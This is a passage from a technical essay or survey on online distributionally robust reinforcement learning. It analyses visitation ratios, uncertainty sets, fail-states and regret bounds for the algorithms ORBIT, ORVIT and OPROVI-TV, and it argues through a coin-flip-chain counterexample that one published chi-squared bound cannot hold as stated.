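The worst-case chance is then p + 1/2, just over one half, and C_vr is 2²ᴬ. Any algorithm has expected robust regret of order 2ᴬ√K or more in some such environment. This bound holds when K is at least A × 2²ᴬ⁺¹, so that the expected number of falls is large enough for the choice of Δ to work.

With 10 actions, the robot falls about once in two million episodes and C_vr is about a million. With 20 actions, it falls about once in two trillion episodes. The problem still has only three states and two steps, and a learner with a generative model could solve it by sampling each of the 20 actions in the ditch.

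The ditch is hard to reach because He and colleagues choose a p that shrinks exponentially as A grows, not because of the number of actions alone. They show that no algorithm can have a guarantee that covers every robust problem and is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, so their positive results assume that C_vr is polynomial in those numbers. They give similar constructions for the chi-squared and KL divergences, with radii that also grow exponentially with A.

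Lu and colleagues describe a variant of their two-state example in which the good state leads to the bad one with a small probability that shrinks with the horizon H, such as 2⁻ᴴ. Every state is then reachable in training, so the nominal distribution has full support, but the learner still needs exponentially many samples to learn about the bad state. They make this point in a remark and do not prove a separate theorem.

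With a horizon of 30, each step on the path would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the ditch. The robot has 29 chances to fall in an episode, so it would fall about once in 37 million episodes. With a horizon of 60, it would fall about once in 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, and no realistic amount of training would be enough. Assuming that every state can be reached in training is therefore not enough to make learning practical. We also have to assume a limit on how rare the states can be.

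### A simulation with a variable ratio

He et al. also tested their ORBIT algorithm in a small simulated environment where they could vary C_vr. The environment has six states, ten actions and three steps, and the robust set uses total variation with a radius of 1/3.

Whatever the learner does in the start state, it goes to a risky state with probability β and to a safe one otherwise. The safe state always leads to a reward of 1/2. In the risky state, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, each of the other nine does so with probability 1/2, and the reward is otherwise 0. The nine worse actions are there only to make the good one harder to find.

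In the worst case, the chance of reaching the risky state rises to β + 1/3. The good action then succeeds with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/6. A learner that knows the good action therefore expects a reward of 1/2 from either state, so the best robust value is 1/2 for every β. C_vr is 3 + 1/β, so lowering β raises C_vr without changing the best robust value.

He and colleagues trained the algorithm for 1,000 episodes at each setting, then ran the learned policy 2,000 times in the worst-case environment. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times and plotted the results for values of C_vr up to about 20. The learned policy's average reward fell further below the optimum as C_vr rose.

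The cause is a shortage of data about the risky state. When C_vr is 5, β is 1/2 and the learner can expect 500 visits in training, or 50 for each action if it divides them evenly. When C_vr is 20, it can expect about 59 visits, or six for each action. A wrong action lowers robust value by (β + 1/3)/3, which falls from 0.28 to 0.13 as C_vr rises from 5 to 20. The average loss still rose, so the algorithm must have chosen wrong actions more often.

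The experiment tests only one algorithm, and its largest ratio is far smaller than the 100,000 for the one-in-a-million ditch. It also shows that C_vr can overstate the difficulty. The largest ratio occurs at the state the learner enters when the good action fails. That state comes at the last step and gives no reward, so the learner has no useful decision to make there. At the risky state, where the decision matters, the ratio is only a third as large, or about 6.7 when C_vr is 20.

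## Does the difficulty depend on how the possible shifts are measured?

Most of the examples so far used total variation. If the possible shifts are instead limited to a chi-squared or KL set of finite radius, a fall that is impossible in training stays impossible. The remaining question is how much more common these shifts can make a fall that is rare in training.

### What a single step can do

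Suppose again that the robot falls once in a million episodes, and set the radius to 0.1 under each measure. Total variation raises the chance of a fall to p + ρ, or about 0.1. For chi-squared, solving the earlier formula for p̃ gives

p̃ = p + √(ρp(1 − p))

which is about 0.0003. The KL formula has no such simple solution, but a numerical search gives about 0.012.

| Measure, with radius 0.1 | Worst-case chance of a fall | C_vr | Lower bound on robust regret after 50 million episodes |
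|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 100,000 | 27,000 |
| KL | 0.012 | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0003 | 320 | 85 |

The last column uses the bound from the three-state example with two actions, 0.038 × p̃ × √(K/p). Under chi-squared, p̃ is close to √(ρp) when p is small, so p̃/√p is close to √ρ. The bound is then about 0.012√K whether the fall happens once in a million episodes or once in a billion. The ratio C_vr grows as p shrinks, but p̃ shrinks too, and the two effects cancel.

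A state too rare to learn about in training also stays too rare to matter much after a single chi-squared step. Suppose the designer tolerates a loss of 0.01 per episode, and a mistake in the ditch adds at most 1 to the loss. The ditch then matters only if, in the worst case, the robot falls into it in at least 1% of episodes. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1, the worst case reaches 1% only if the robot falls in about once every 1,200 training episodes, which is often enough to learn from.

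The problem is harder under KL. With the same radius and tolerance, a ditch that the robot falls into once in six million training episodes can still matter. If the designer halves the tolerance to 0.005, so can one that it falls into once in about 260 billion. Under total variation, a ditch can matter even if the robot never falls into it in training.

The measures come in the same order if a penalty replaces the fixed limit on the shift. In this version, which He and colleagues also study, the imagined opponent may choose any environment but incurs a penalty of β times its distance from the nominal one. Suppose β is 0.1, the ditch is worth 0 and the path is worth 1. Under total variation, moving all the probability to the ditch adds a penalty of at most 0.1 and lowers the robot's reward by almost 1, so the fall becomes certain. Under KL, the chance of a fall rises from one in a million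 to about 0.02, and under chi-squared it rises to only six in a million.

### Two published answers

He et al. argue that robust regret must grow with C_vr under all three measures, but they treat p̃ as a constant in their lower bound. For a single chi-squared step, p̃ stays constant as p shrinks only if the radius grows roughly as 1/p. Their exponentially hard chi-squared example therefore needs a radius of about 2²ᴬ⁻¹. With ten actions, that is about 524,000, far larger than a designer would normally consider.

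The published radius for KL is the same enormous value, but it doesn't need to be. A KL radius of about 6.6 is enough to raise a probability from one in two million to one half, so the one-step example is much more relevant to KL than it appears from the published radius.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) take the opposite view in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, which contains the full proofs for the work that appeared at the AAAI conference as *ORVIT*. They accept that rarely visited states cause an information deficit under total variation, but say that chi-squared and KL sets do not have this problem. Their algorithm, also called ORVIT, needs no fail-states and no limit on C_vr.

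ORVIT estimates the nominal transition probabilities by counting what has happened so far. From these it computes an upper and a lower estimate of the robust value of each action, using an exploration bonus. In each episode it follows the actions with the highest upper estimates. For chi-squared sets of any radius, Ghosh and colleagues give the regret bound

Regret(K) = Õ(√(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK))

where S is the number of states and Õ hides constants and powers of logarithms. This is polynomial in the horizon and contains nothing that measures how rare a state is.

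Their KL bound is very different:

Regret(K) = Õ(√(H⁴ exp(2H²) SAK / (P_min ρ²)))

Here P_min is a positive lower bound on the nominal probability of every possible transition. The factor exp(2H²) is so large that, with a horizon of 40, the bound is no better than the trivial one until K passes about 10¹³⁸⁹. The conference version attributes the dependence on P_min to the real difficulty of guarding against very unlikely transitions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that rare states are harmless under KL.

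The lower bounds in the same work do not answer this question. The chi-squared proof derives the factor p̃/√p and then sets p to 1/2, so its hard example has no rare state. For KL, the comparison table gives a lower bound with P_min in the denominator, but the theorem has 1 − P_min there, which approaches 1 as P_min shrinks. The theorem therefore does not show that the upper bound's dependence on P_min is tight.

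*ORVIT* also objects that nobody can know in advance whether C_vr is small. This is a fair objection to the guarantee, since a designer who cannot check C_vr does not know how many episodes are enough. But the designer can still run the rival algorithm, ORBIT, without knowing C_vr, because He and colleagues use it only in their analysis.

Ghosh and colleagues are therefore right about chi-squared for a single step. But an episode has many steps, and the shift can act at each one.

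### A chain of coin flips

We can test the chi-squared bound by hand with an example that appears in neither paper. An episode begins with up to h flips of a fair coin. Each flip either ends the episode with a reward of 1 or lets the learner continue. If the learner continues after all h flips, it reaches a final state where it chooses between two actions. The right action gives an average reward of 3/4 and the wrong one 1/4. The learner's actions don't affect the coin flips, and nothing else in the environment is random.

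Let the chi-squared radius be 1. Changing the chance of continuing from 1/2 to 1 has a divergence of

(1 − ½)² / (½ × ½) = 1

so the set just allows it. Exiting pays 1 and continuing can never be worth more than 3/4, so the worst case makes every flip continue. The radius applies separately at each step, and the opponent can therefore do this h times.

In training, the learner reaches the final state with probability 2⁻ʰ. In the worst-case environment it gets there every time, so C_vr is 2ʰ. The robust value is 3/4 for a policy that would choose the right action there and 1/4 for one that would choose the wrong action, a gap of 1/2.

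Now consider two possible worlds that differ only in which action is right. Until the learner first reaches the final state, its data have the same distribution in both. The probability that it has not got there before episode k is (1 − 2⁻ʰ)ᵏ⁻¹. As with the unreachable ditch, the expected robust regrets of that episode in the two worlds add up to at least the gap times this probability. Summing over episodes gives

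Regret₁(K) + Regret₂(K) ≥ ½ × 2ʰ × [1 − (1 − 2⁻ʰ)ᴷ]

When K is 2ʰ, the expression in brackets is at least 0.632, so in at least one world the expected robust regret is 0.158 × 2ʰ or more. With 20 flips and about a million episodes, this bound is roughly 166,000. Over the same episodes, a learner that always chose the wrong action would lose only about half a unit of reward in training.

With payoffs as far apart as 3/4 and 1/4, the learner can identify the right action after reaching the final state a few dozen times, and its regret then levels off. The proof by He and colleagues lets the difference between the payoffs shrink as K grows. In that case, their formula with p = 2⁻ʰ and p̃ = 1 gives a lower bound on regret of 0.038 × √(2ʰK) for every K above 2ʰ.

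### The conflict with the published bound

The ORVIT bound assumes that the reward for each state and action is fixed, so we need to adapt the example before comparing the two. We can let the final action lead to a state with reward 1, with probability 3/4 if the action is right and 1/4 if it is wrong. The shift then also affects this transition, lowering the chance of success from 3/4 to 0.317 for the right action and from 1/4 to zero for the wrong one. The gap between the two actions falls from 0.5 to 0.317, and the lower bound at K = 2ʰ becomes about 0.1 × 2ʰ.

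This version has h + 3 states, two actions and h + 2 steps. The table compares its robust regret with the ORVIT expression, leaving out the constants and logarithms.

| Flips | Episodes, K = 2ʰ | Lower bound from the chain | √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁶ |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

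The omitted constants may be large. One factor in the proof approaches e¹⁶, about nine million, when the radius is 1, so the row for 40 flips does not by itself disprove the chi-squared bound. But the chain's regret grows as 2ʰ, while the published expression grows as 2ʰᐟ² times a polynomial in h. For long enough chains, the regret exceeds that expression whatever the fixed constant and the power of the logarithm, so the bound cannot hold as stated.

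The ORVIT bound holds with high probability and the chain's bound is an average, but this difference does not reconcile them either. No episode can add more than 0.317 to the regret, so a 1% chance that the ORVIT bound fails adds at most about 0.003K to the average, far less than 0.1K.

He and colleagues' bounds for ORBIT are consistent with the chain because they contain C_vr, which is 2ʰ here. The ORVIT bound for KL is also consistent with it, since exp(2H²) is far larger than 2ʰ.

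### Where the two proofs part

Both proofs start from the error in the learner's estimate, which is the difference between its upper estimate of the robust value and the value its policy achieves. The error at each step is a bonus plus the average error at the next state, weighted by the worst-case probabilities. But a state's bonus shrinks only when the learner visits that state in training, and training follows the nominal probabilities. The proofs therefore have to relate visits under the worst-case probabilities to visits under the nominal ones.

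He and colleagues add up the bonuses along the paths the policy would take in the worst-case environment, then use C_vr to relate those visits to visits in training. In their KL proof, Ghosh and colleagues do the same one step at a time. Each step introduces a factor of exp(H/η), where η is a lower limit they assume for a variable in the worst-case calculation. Over H steps this compounds to exp(H²/η), which produces the enormous factor in their bound.

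Their chi-squared proof has no comparable penalty. It takes the difference between the upper and lower estimates at the next state, drops the lower estimate, and averages the upper one with the nominal probabilities. Dropping the lower estimate is valid because it can only make the error bound larger. The proof then subtracts from that average the difference between the two estimates at the next state the learner actually reaches. Because the first quantity omits the lower estimate, the result averages to the nominal average of the lower estimate, which is zero or more, rather than to zero.

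The proof nevertheless applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality as if the average were zero. Under this inequality, the sum of K bounded terms is unlikely to be much larger than √K if each term averages zero given what came before. The inequality gives no such limit for terms with a positive average. If the lower estimate averages 0.5, the terms from one step add up to about 500,000 over a million episodes, while √K is 1,000.

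Neither the full text nor the conference version includes a condition that would exclude the chain, such as a limit on the radius or the horizon. There appears to be no published correction or reply. A polynomial bound may still be provable for a narrower class of chi-squared problems, such as one that excludes this chain.

### Many small shifts

The chain does not need a radius as large as 1. For any chi-squared radius ρ, if each flip continues with probability 1/(1 + ρ) in training, the set is just large enough to include a shift that makes continuing certain. The learner then reaches the end with probability (1 + ρ)⁻ʰ in training and 1 in the worst case. The same construction works for KL if the chance of continuing is e^(−ρ), and for total variation if it is 1 − ρ.

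| Measure, with radius 0.1 | Chance of continuing in training | Flips until the end is a one-in-a-million state |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.900 | 132 |
| KL | 0.905 | 139 |
| Chi-squared | 0.909 | 145 |

The three measures differ greatly for a single rare event, but they nearly agree for this chain. The final state is rare only because so many common events have to happen in a row. Each flip usually lets the chain continue, and making a common event certain requires a shift of about the same size under all three measures.

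This also shows when chi-squared shifts are mild. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any state that the learner reaches after h steps satisfies

p̃² ≤ (1 + ρ)ʰ p

and the chain reaches this limit exactly. If ρ is at most 1/H, the factor (1 + ρ)ʰ stays below e, about 2.7, throughout the episode. A rare state then stays fairly rare after all the steps together, much as it does after one. With a radius of 0.1, that covers horizons of up to ten steps. If the radius stays fixed while the horizon grows, the factor grows exponentially.

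For KL, a radius of ln 2 (about 0.69) is enough to make a fair coin always land the same way, so it allows the same chain as a chi-squared radius of 1. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, that once the KL radius reaches ln(1/P_min), the opponent can put all the probability on whichever possible next state is worst. The robust value then depends only on which transitions can happen, not on how likely they are.

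Wang and colleagues give the learner a generative model, and in this regime it needs on the order of SA/P_min queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of queries depends on P_min, the probability of the rarest single transition, because the learner has to see each possible outcome at least once. For fair coin flips, P_min is 1/2 however many flips there are. An online learner has to get through all h flips in one episode, so the amount of data it needs depends on the product of their probabilities, 2⁻ʰ.

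### What the ORVIT experiments can show

Ghosh and colleagues tested ORVIT on two small games. In the gambler's problem, a player bets on a biased coin until they reach a target, run out of money or run out of time. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid and tries not to fall into a hole. The horizons were 40 and 80 steps, the radius was 0.05 for chi-squared and 0.1 for KL, and each result averaged ten runs. Over 2,000 episodes, ORVIT had lower robust regret than UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also needed fewer episodes than UCB-VI or ORBIT to reach a given accuracy.

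These results are evidence that ORVIT works well on the two games, but they hardly test the claim about rare states. With a chi-squared radius of 0.05, even a chain of 80 steps, the length of an episode, would end in a state that the learner reaches about once in 50 episodes, or about 40 times during training. The games also have fail-states (a gambler with no money, an agent in a hole), and knowing little about these states does not hurt the learner.

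### Is it enough that every state is possible in training?

Ghosh, Atia and Wang also studied several learners acting together, in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (September 2026). They call it essential that the robust set contain only transitions that are possible in training, because regret can otherwise be exponential. They add that chi-squared and KL sets meet this condition automatically.

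The coin-flip chain also meets this condition, because every state has a positive probability in training and the worst case introduces no new transitions. With 60 flips, the learner would still need about 10¹⁸ episodes to expect one visit to the state where its choice matters.

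## Under what conditions is online training enough?

In an early paper on the online problem, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) claimed that full support is enough, meaning that every transition has a positive probability in training. Under this assumption, and with a total-variation set, they claimed that their algorithm's robust regret is at most of order H²S√(AK), apart from logarithmic factors. Because the transition probabilities do not appear in the bound, they suspected that a better analysis could drop the assumption, which they called mostly a technical convenience.

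Two later papers found the proof flawed. Lu and colleagues trace the error to a misused lemma, and He and colleagues report flaws in the proofs of two lemmas in the 2024 conference version.

The earlier two-state example shows that the claim itself is also false. Suppose the robot now falls from the path with probability 10⁻¹² in training, so that every transition is possible. After 10¹² episodes, the learner still has a 37% chance of never having tried a bank when the choice mattered. Its expected robust regret is at least 22 billion in one of the two worlds, while the claimed bound is about 180 million before its constant factor. The gap grows without limit as falls become rarer and training longer, so no constant would make the bound hold.

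The error does not affect the experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which agents given robust training earned more reward than agents given ordinary training on perturbed versions of a five-by-five grid. But results from one small grid are not enough to establish a claim about every environment with full support.

Online training is enough only under conditions that guarantee enough visits to the states that matter or ensure that the states it misses do not matter.

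### When the worst state is worth nothing

For a total-variation set, the robust Bellman equation needs the lowest average future value over all next-state distributions within ρ of the nominal one. Lu and colleagues calculate it with a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η. Slightly rearranged, it is

lowest average = max over η of { Σ P(s′) min[V(s′), η] − ρ(η − min V) }

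Here P is the nominal distribution, V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, and min V is the lowest value of any state, whether or not training can reach it. The number η is at least min V and acts as a cap on the values. At the best η, the formula gives the average that remains after the worst case has moved probability ρ from the best next states to the worst state of all. (An earlier version was off by a factor of one half, as He and colleagues pointed out.)

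Training data can supply every term except min V. In the original example, where training never reaches the ditch, the path is worth 1.9 at step 2 and ρ is 0.1. The best η is then 1.9, and the formula gives

1.9 − 0.1 × (1.9 − min V) = 1.71 + 0.1 × min V

The ditch has the lowest value, which is 0.8 if the robot picks the better bank and 0.1 if it picks the worse one. The lowest-value term accounts for the entire 0.07 gap between the two policies.

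Now suppose there is also a pit beside the path. The pit is a fail-state, so a robot that falls in earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The lowest value is then 0 whichever bank the robot prefers, and both policies have a robust value of 2.71 at the start. The learner no longer needs the missing fact, because in the worst case the robot now falls into the pit instead of the ditch.

The robot still has learned nothing about the banks. If slips on the real path lead to the ditch, a robot that picks the worse bank may earn 0.07 less per episode than it could have. Its robust regret is still zero, because no policy can guarantee more than 2.71 across the whole set. The pit makes the learning problem easier because, with a harsher worst case, the robot can reach zero robust regret without learning which bank is better.

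Lu and colleagues assume only that the lowest optimal robust value of any state at the first step is zero, which they call the vanishing minimal value assumption. Since rewards cannot be negative, some state is then worth zero at every later step too, under any policy.

A fail-state satisfies this assumption. So does a ditch that gives no reward and that the robot escapes with probability at most ρ, whatever action it takes, because the worst case can reduce that probability to zero.

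### Can a designer check for such a state?

Designers often know about fail-states because they built them in. Many simulated environments end the episode when a robot crashes. Lu and colleagues treat a severe backlog as an emergency fail-state in their inventory example.

Training data can also provide evidence, but not for a state the robot never reaches in training. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of escape only has to be 0.1 or less. If the robot tries an action 29 times in a state without escaping, the designer can be 95% confident that the action's chance of escape there is at most 0.1.

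The state also has to be the worst one. If rewards are negative because every step uses fuel, a crash stops the losses, so some other state may be worse. It is less important that the state's value is zero, because in episodes of fixed length a designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing which policy is best. It is then enough to know the lowest value at each step.

A designer could also add an imaginary pit to any problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where ρ is zero, the pit has no effect because no environment in the set leads to it. When ρ is positive, the pit changes the problem, as the drop from 2.79 to 2.71 shows, and the learner optimises against a disaster that the designer may have no reason to expect.

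### Why rare states stay rare

The pit also helps when training reaches the ditch. The first robot falls into the ditch with probability 0.01. Without a pit, a radius of 0.1 raised the loss for choosing the wrong bank from 0.005 to 0.055 per episode. With a pit, the worst case moves probability 0.1 from the path to the pit and leaves the chance of entering the ditch at 0.01, so the robust loss is 0.005, the same as in training.

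Lu and colleagues express this as an equivalence between two robust sets. In the worst case, the robot avoids the pit with probability 0.9. Given that it does, it stays on the path with probability 0.89/0.9, or about 0.989, and falls into the ditch with probability 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. Both are at most 1/0.9 times their nominal values. In general, if the lowest value is zero,

lowest average over the total-variation set = (1 − ρ) × lowest average over the ratio set

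where the ratio set contains every distribution in which no next state is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training.

The ratio set limits how much a state's probability can grow relative to training at each step, but this growth can compound. After 60 steps with ρ = 0.1, a state could be 556 times as likely as in training. The factor of 1 − ρ also compounds, and after 60 steps it divides the weight of that state's value by 556. A mistake in a rare state therefore does no more harm in the worst case than the training probabilities suggest.

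He and colleagues reach the same conclusion in terms of visits. They prove that, with fail-states, the worst case never makes a transition to any state other than a fail-state more likely than it is in training. The visitation ratio is therefore at most 1 for every state where a decision matters. It can be infinite for the pit, so a large C_vr does not always mean a problem is hard.

The proof moves probability to a fail-state, so the robust set must allow that move from every state. A total-variation set that admits new transitions always allows it. Under the narrower definition that He and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, which excludes new transitions, the fail-state helps only where training can already lead to it.

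For the same reason, an unreachable pit does not help with chi-squared or KL sets. If we added one to the earlier chain of coin flips, no environment in the set would ever lead to it, and the chain would remain exponentially hard.

### The OPROVI-TV algorithm

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, uses the vanishing minimal value assumption. Like ORVIT, it estimates the transition probabilities by counting, computes an upper and a lower estimate of each action's robust value, and takes the action with the highest upper estimate. If it has never tried an action in some state, it treats all next states as equally likely.

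The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using the dual formula with min V set to zero. It adds an exploration bonus to get the upper estimate and subtracts the bonus to get the lower one. The bonus is larger when the value of the next state varies more.

The algorithm also caps every upper estimate at H or 1/ρ, whichever is smaller. In the worst case, the robot can move to a worthless state with probability ρ at each step, so no policy can have a robust value above 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …, which is less than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the robust value stays below 10 even in an episode of 1,000 steps.

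After K episodes, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random. The number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best robust value is, apart from constants and logarithms,

min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA/ε²

With 25 states, four actions, 40 steps, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 160 million. The expression does not depend on how rare any state is, so the result would be the same if one of the 25 states came up once in a trillion episodes.

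With ρ = 0 the expression becomes H³SA/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary online learning, or 640 million in this example. A larger radius therefore reduces the amount of training needed, because it narrows the range of values that the learner has to estimate. The expression also has the same form as the best possible rate with a generative model in a related problem without a fixed horizon. (The units differ, since that rate counts single samples and Lu and colleagues count episodes.)

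The algorithm extends to a game in which an opponent also chooses actions and may adapt between episodes. This extension requires the lowest robust value to be zero for every pair of policies the two players might use. If the opponent has B actions, the robust regret is at most of order min{H, 1/ρ} × HS√(ABK), ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Limiting how much likelier a transition can become

A designer can also choose the ratio set from the start, without any fail-state. The robust set then contains every distribution that satisfies

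P̃(s′) ≤ P(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every next state s′

Lu and colleagues show that a learner can solve problems online in which transitions that are impossible in training remain impossible, if later rewards count for less. The reward at step h is multiplied by γʰ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 − ρ. They add an imaginary fail-state, rescale the rewards and run OPROVI-TV, which gives the same regret bound as before. The imaginary state does no harm here because the rescaling exactly compensates for the probability that the worst case shifts to it.

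The coin-flip chain shows why the discount matters. With ρ = 1/2, the ratio set allows a fair coin to come up the same way every time, so after h flips the final state can be 2ʰ times as likely as in training. If γ is also 1/2, the choice in that state counts for only 2⁻ʰ as much, and the two factors cancel. If γ is 0.9, a chain of 60 flips forces an expected robust regret of at least 3 × 10¹⁴ in one of the two worlds over about 10¹⁸ episodes. With K = 2ʰ episodes, this lower bound grows as 1.8ʰ, much faster than √K.

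The condition on γ is strict. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, ρ can be at most 0.01, so no transition's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its training value. For example, a 0.01 chance of falling could rise only to 0.0101.

Without a discount, the ratio set is still mild if episodes are short, because no state can become more than (1 − ρ)^−(H−1) times as likely. This factor is less than 2.72 if ρ is at most 1/H.

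A designer can check these limits before any training, since they depend only on ρ, γ and H. But training data cannot show whether the real environment will stay within the ratio limit, or within the radius under any other measure.

### A moderate visitation ratio

He et al. assume that C_vr is at most polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. They do not restrict rewards or require a worthless state. Their algorithm, ORBIT, covers all three measures of distance, with a separate dual formula for each.

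For total variation, ORBIT keeps the term min V and computes it from its own optimistic estimates. A ditch the robot has never entered has the highest possible estimate, so ORBIT treats it as harmless. The estimate falls only as the robot tries the banks and the bonus shrinks. A moderate C_vr ensures that any state common in the worst case also comes up often enough in training for this correction to happen.

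The table gives the main term of each regret bound, without constants or logarithms. As before, P_min is a positive lower bound on the probability of every transition that can happen in training.

| Measure | Bound on ORBIT's robust regret |
|---|---|
| Total variation | H²√(C_vr S³AK) |
| Chi-squared | (1 + √ρ) H²√(C_vr S³AK) |
| KL | (1 + H√S/(ρP_min)) H√(C_vr SAK) |

All three bounds grow as √(C_vr K), like the lower bound. Each also has a second term proportional to C_vr that does not grow with K. Under total variation, the second term is larger for roughly the first C_vr × SA episodes. In the three-state example with a one-in-a-million fall, this is about 600,000 episodes, close to the roughly one million episodes over which the lower bound grows in proportion to K.

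The bounds grow much faster with the numbers of states and steps. In the 25-state problem above, even with C_vr equal to 1, the total-variation bound on the number of episodes is 100,000 times the bound for OPROVI-TV. Both are upper bounds, so the algorithms themselves may differ much less.

The radius ρ also has opposite effects in the two guarantees. He and colleagues point out that a larger ρ permits larger shifts, which raises C_vr and therefore the regret bound. In the guarantee with a worthless state, a larger ρ makes learning easier, because the shifts lead to that state, where the learner has no decision to make.

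### What the Frozen Lake experiment tests

He and colleagues tested ORBIT on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, using 1,000 training episodes of 25 steps each. In training, the agent moved in its intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slipped to one side. It earned a reward of 1 only if it ended the episode at the goal. In the test environments, the agent could also move opposite to its intended direction, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.3.

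For each of the three measures, the researchers ran one version of ORBIT with a fixed limit on the shift and one with a penalty. They averaged the reward over 500 test runs and repeated the training 20 times. The robust versions did better than ordinary training in most cases. In a separate problem with five states, all the robust policies did better than the ordinary one once the perturbation passed 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

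These results show that robust planning can help when the environment changes, but they provide little evidence about C_vr. A hole in the ice is a fail-state, and the five-state problem also has a state that gives no reward and the agent cannot leave, so under total variation both problems also satisfy the assumption of Lu and colleagues. The six-state simulation described earlier is the only one of their experiments that varies C_vr.

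The experiments also used much smaller bonuses than the theory requires. For total variation on the usual 16-square lake, with a 1% chance of failure allowed, the theorem's bonus is about 6,350 divided by the square root of the number of trials. Even if the agent took the same action in the same square at every step of all 1,000 episodes, the bonus for that action would still be about 40. No estimate can exceed 25, so the algorithm as analysed would have learned nothing in that time. In practice, He and colleagues tuned the constant in the bonus by experiment and used 0.001 for total variation.

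The regret bound for the version with a KL penalty contains a factor of e^(H/β), where H is the number of steps and β is the size of the penalty. The experiment used 25 steps and β = 0.1, which makes this factor about 10¹⁰⁸, so the theorem can't explain the good performance on the lake.

### Why training data cannot certify a small C_vr

To calculate C_vr, a designer needs the visitation probabilities of every policy in both the nominal and the worst-case environment. The nominal probabilities are hardest to estimate for the same states that make the ratio large. Suppose a robot completes a million episodes without falling into a ditch that the designer knows about. The designer can then be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below about three in a million. If a total-variation shift can raise that chance to 0.1, C_vr is probably above 33,000. But the episodes give no lower limit on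 the chance of a fall, so C_vr could be arbitrarily large.

The worst-case probabilities may also be impossible to determine from the data. The worst case sends the robot to whichever state has the lowest value, and that value depends on transitions out of states that the robot may never have visited. If there are two unexplored ditches, the designer cannot tell from the data which is worse.

In a small environment where every state comes up often, a learner can estimate all these quantities. A designer who knows more about how the environment works can also bound C_vr. If every action leads to every state with probability at least m, then every policy visits every state with at least that probability at each step after the first, and C_vr is at most 1/m. The full-support assumption of Dong and colleagues gives no such numerical limit. Requiring such an m is very demanding, however. With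 1,000 states, m can be at most 0.001, and in most real environments a robot can't jump from any state to any other in one step.

### Assuming a policy that goes everywhere

Some of the earliest online results avoid C_vr by assuming that the learner already has a policy that explores well. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) studies a learner that follows one fixed policy, called the behaviour policy, in a single long run without episodes. In its robust set, the environment behaves as in training with probability 1 − R at each step, and with probability R the next state can be any state.

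Their method is a robust version of Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, the learner updates the entry for the action it just took. It weights the value of the next state it observed by 1 − R and the value of the worst state in the table by R. The method needs no model of the transition probabilities, so it uses little memory.

The original difficulty remains with this set. With R = 0.1, the worst case still sends the robot into the unreachable ditch with probability 0.1, and the gap between the two banks falls only from 0.07 to 0.063. Wang and Zou rule the example out by assumption. They require the behaviour policy to settle into the same long-run frequencies wherever it starts, and their bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair. If the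 robot never enters the ditch, μ_min is zero and the bound is infinite.

Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, make a stronger assumption for problems with too many states to list. For each policy, there must be an exploration policy that visits every state in the nominal environment and satisfies

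γ × P̃(s′) ≤ β × P(s′) for every next state s′

Here P̃ is any permitted next-state distribution under the original policy, P is the nominal distribution under the exploration policy, γ is the discount factor, and β is a number below 1. So no transition can become more than 1/γ times as likely as it is in training under the exploration policy. Lu and colleagues need the same limit on their ratio set. With γ = 0.99, this limit again allows an increase of only about 1%. Panaganti and Kalathil acknowledge that the assumption looks restrictive, but they need it to prove that their method converges.

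The most recent work on exploratory policies, *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025, revised October 2026), keeps the weaker assumption and improves the bound. It handles total-variation sets by altering the observed data. For each state-action pair, the algorithm estimates a threshold that separates the most valuable next states, with total probability ρ, from the rest. If the observed next state is above the threshold, the algorithm replaces it with the state that has the lowest estimated value. If it is at the threshold, the algorithm replaces it with just enough probability to bring the total probability of replacement to ρ. The altered samples then follow the worst-case distribution, even though every observation comes from the nominal environment.

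Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of steps that the algorithm needs is

1 / (μ_min ε²(1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, ρ}) + t_mix / (μ_min(1 − γ))

where t_mix is roughly the time the run takes to forget its starting point. An earlier bound for a chi-squared version of the problem grew as 1/μ_min⁹.

With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 1 million divided by μ_min, or 100 million steps if the rarest pair makes up 1% of the run. If the robot is in the ditch for one step in a million and tries each of two banks equally often, the term rises to 2 trillion steps. Jiao and Li describe μ_min as an information bottleneck for this reason.

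C_vr is large only if a shift can make a rare state much more common. A small μ_min raises this bound even if the state stays rare after the shift, or if it is a pit where no decision matters.

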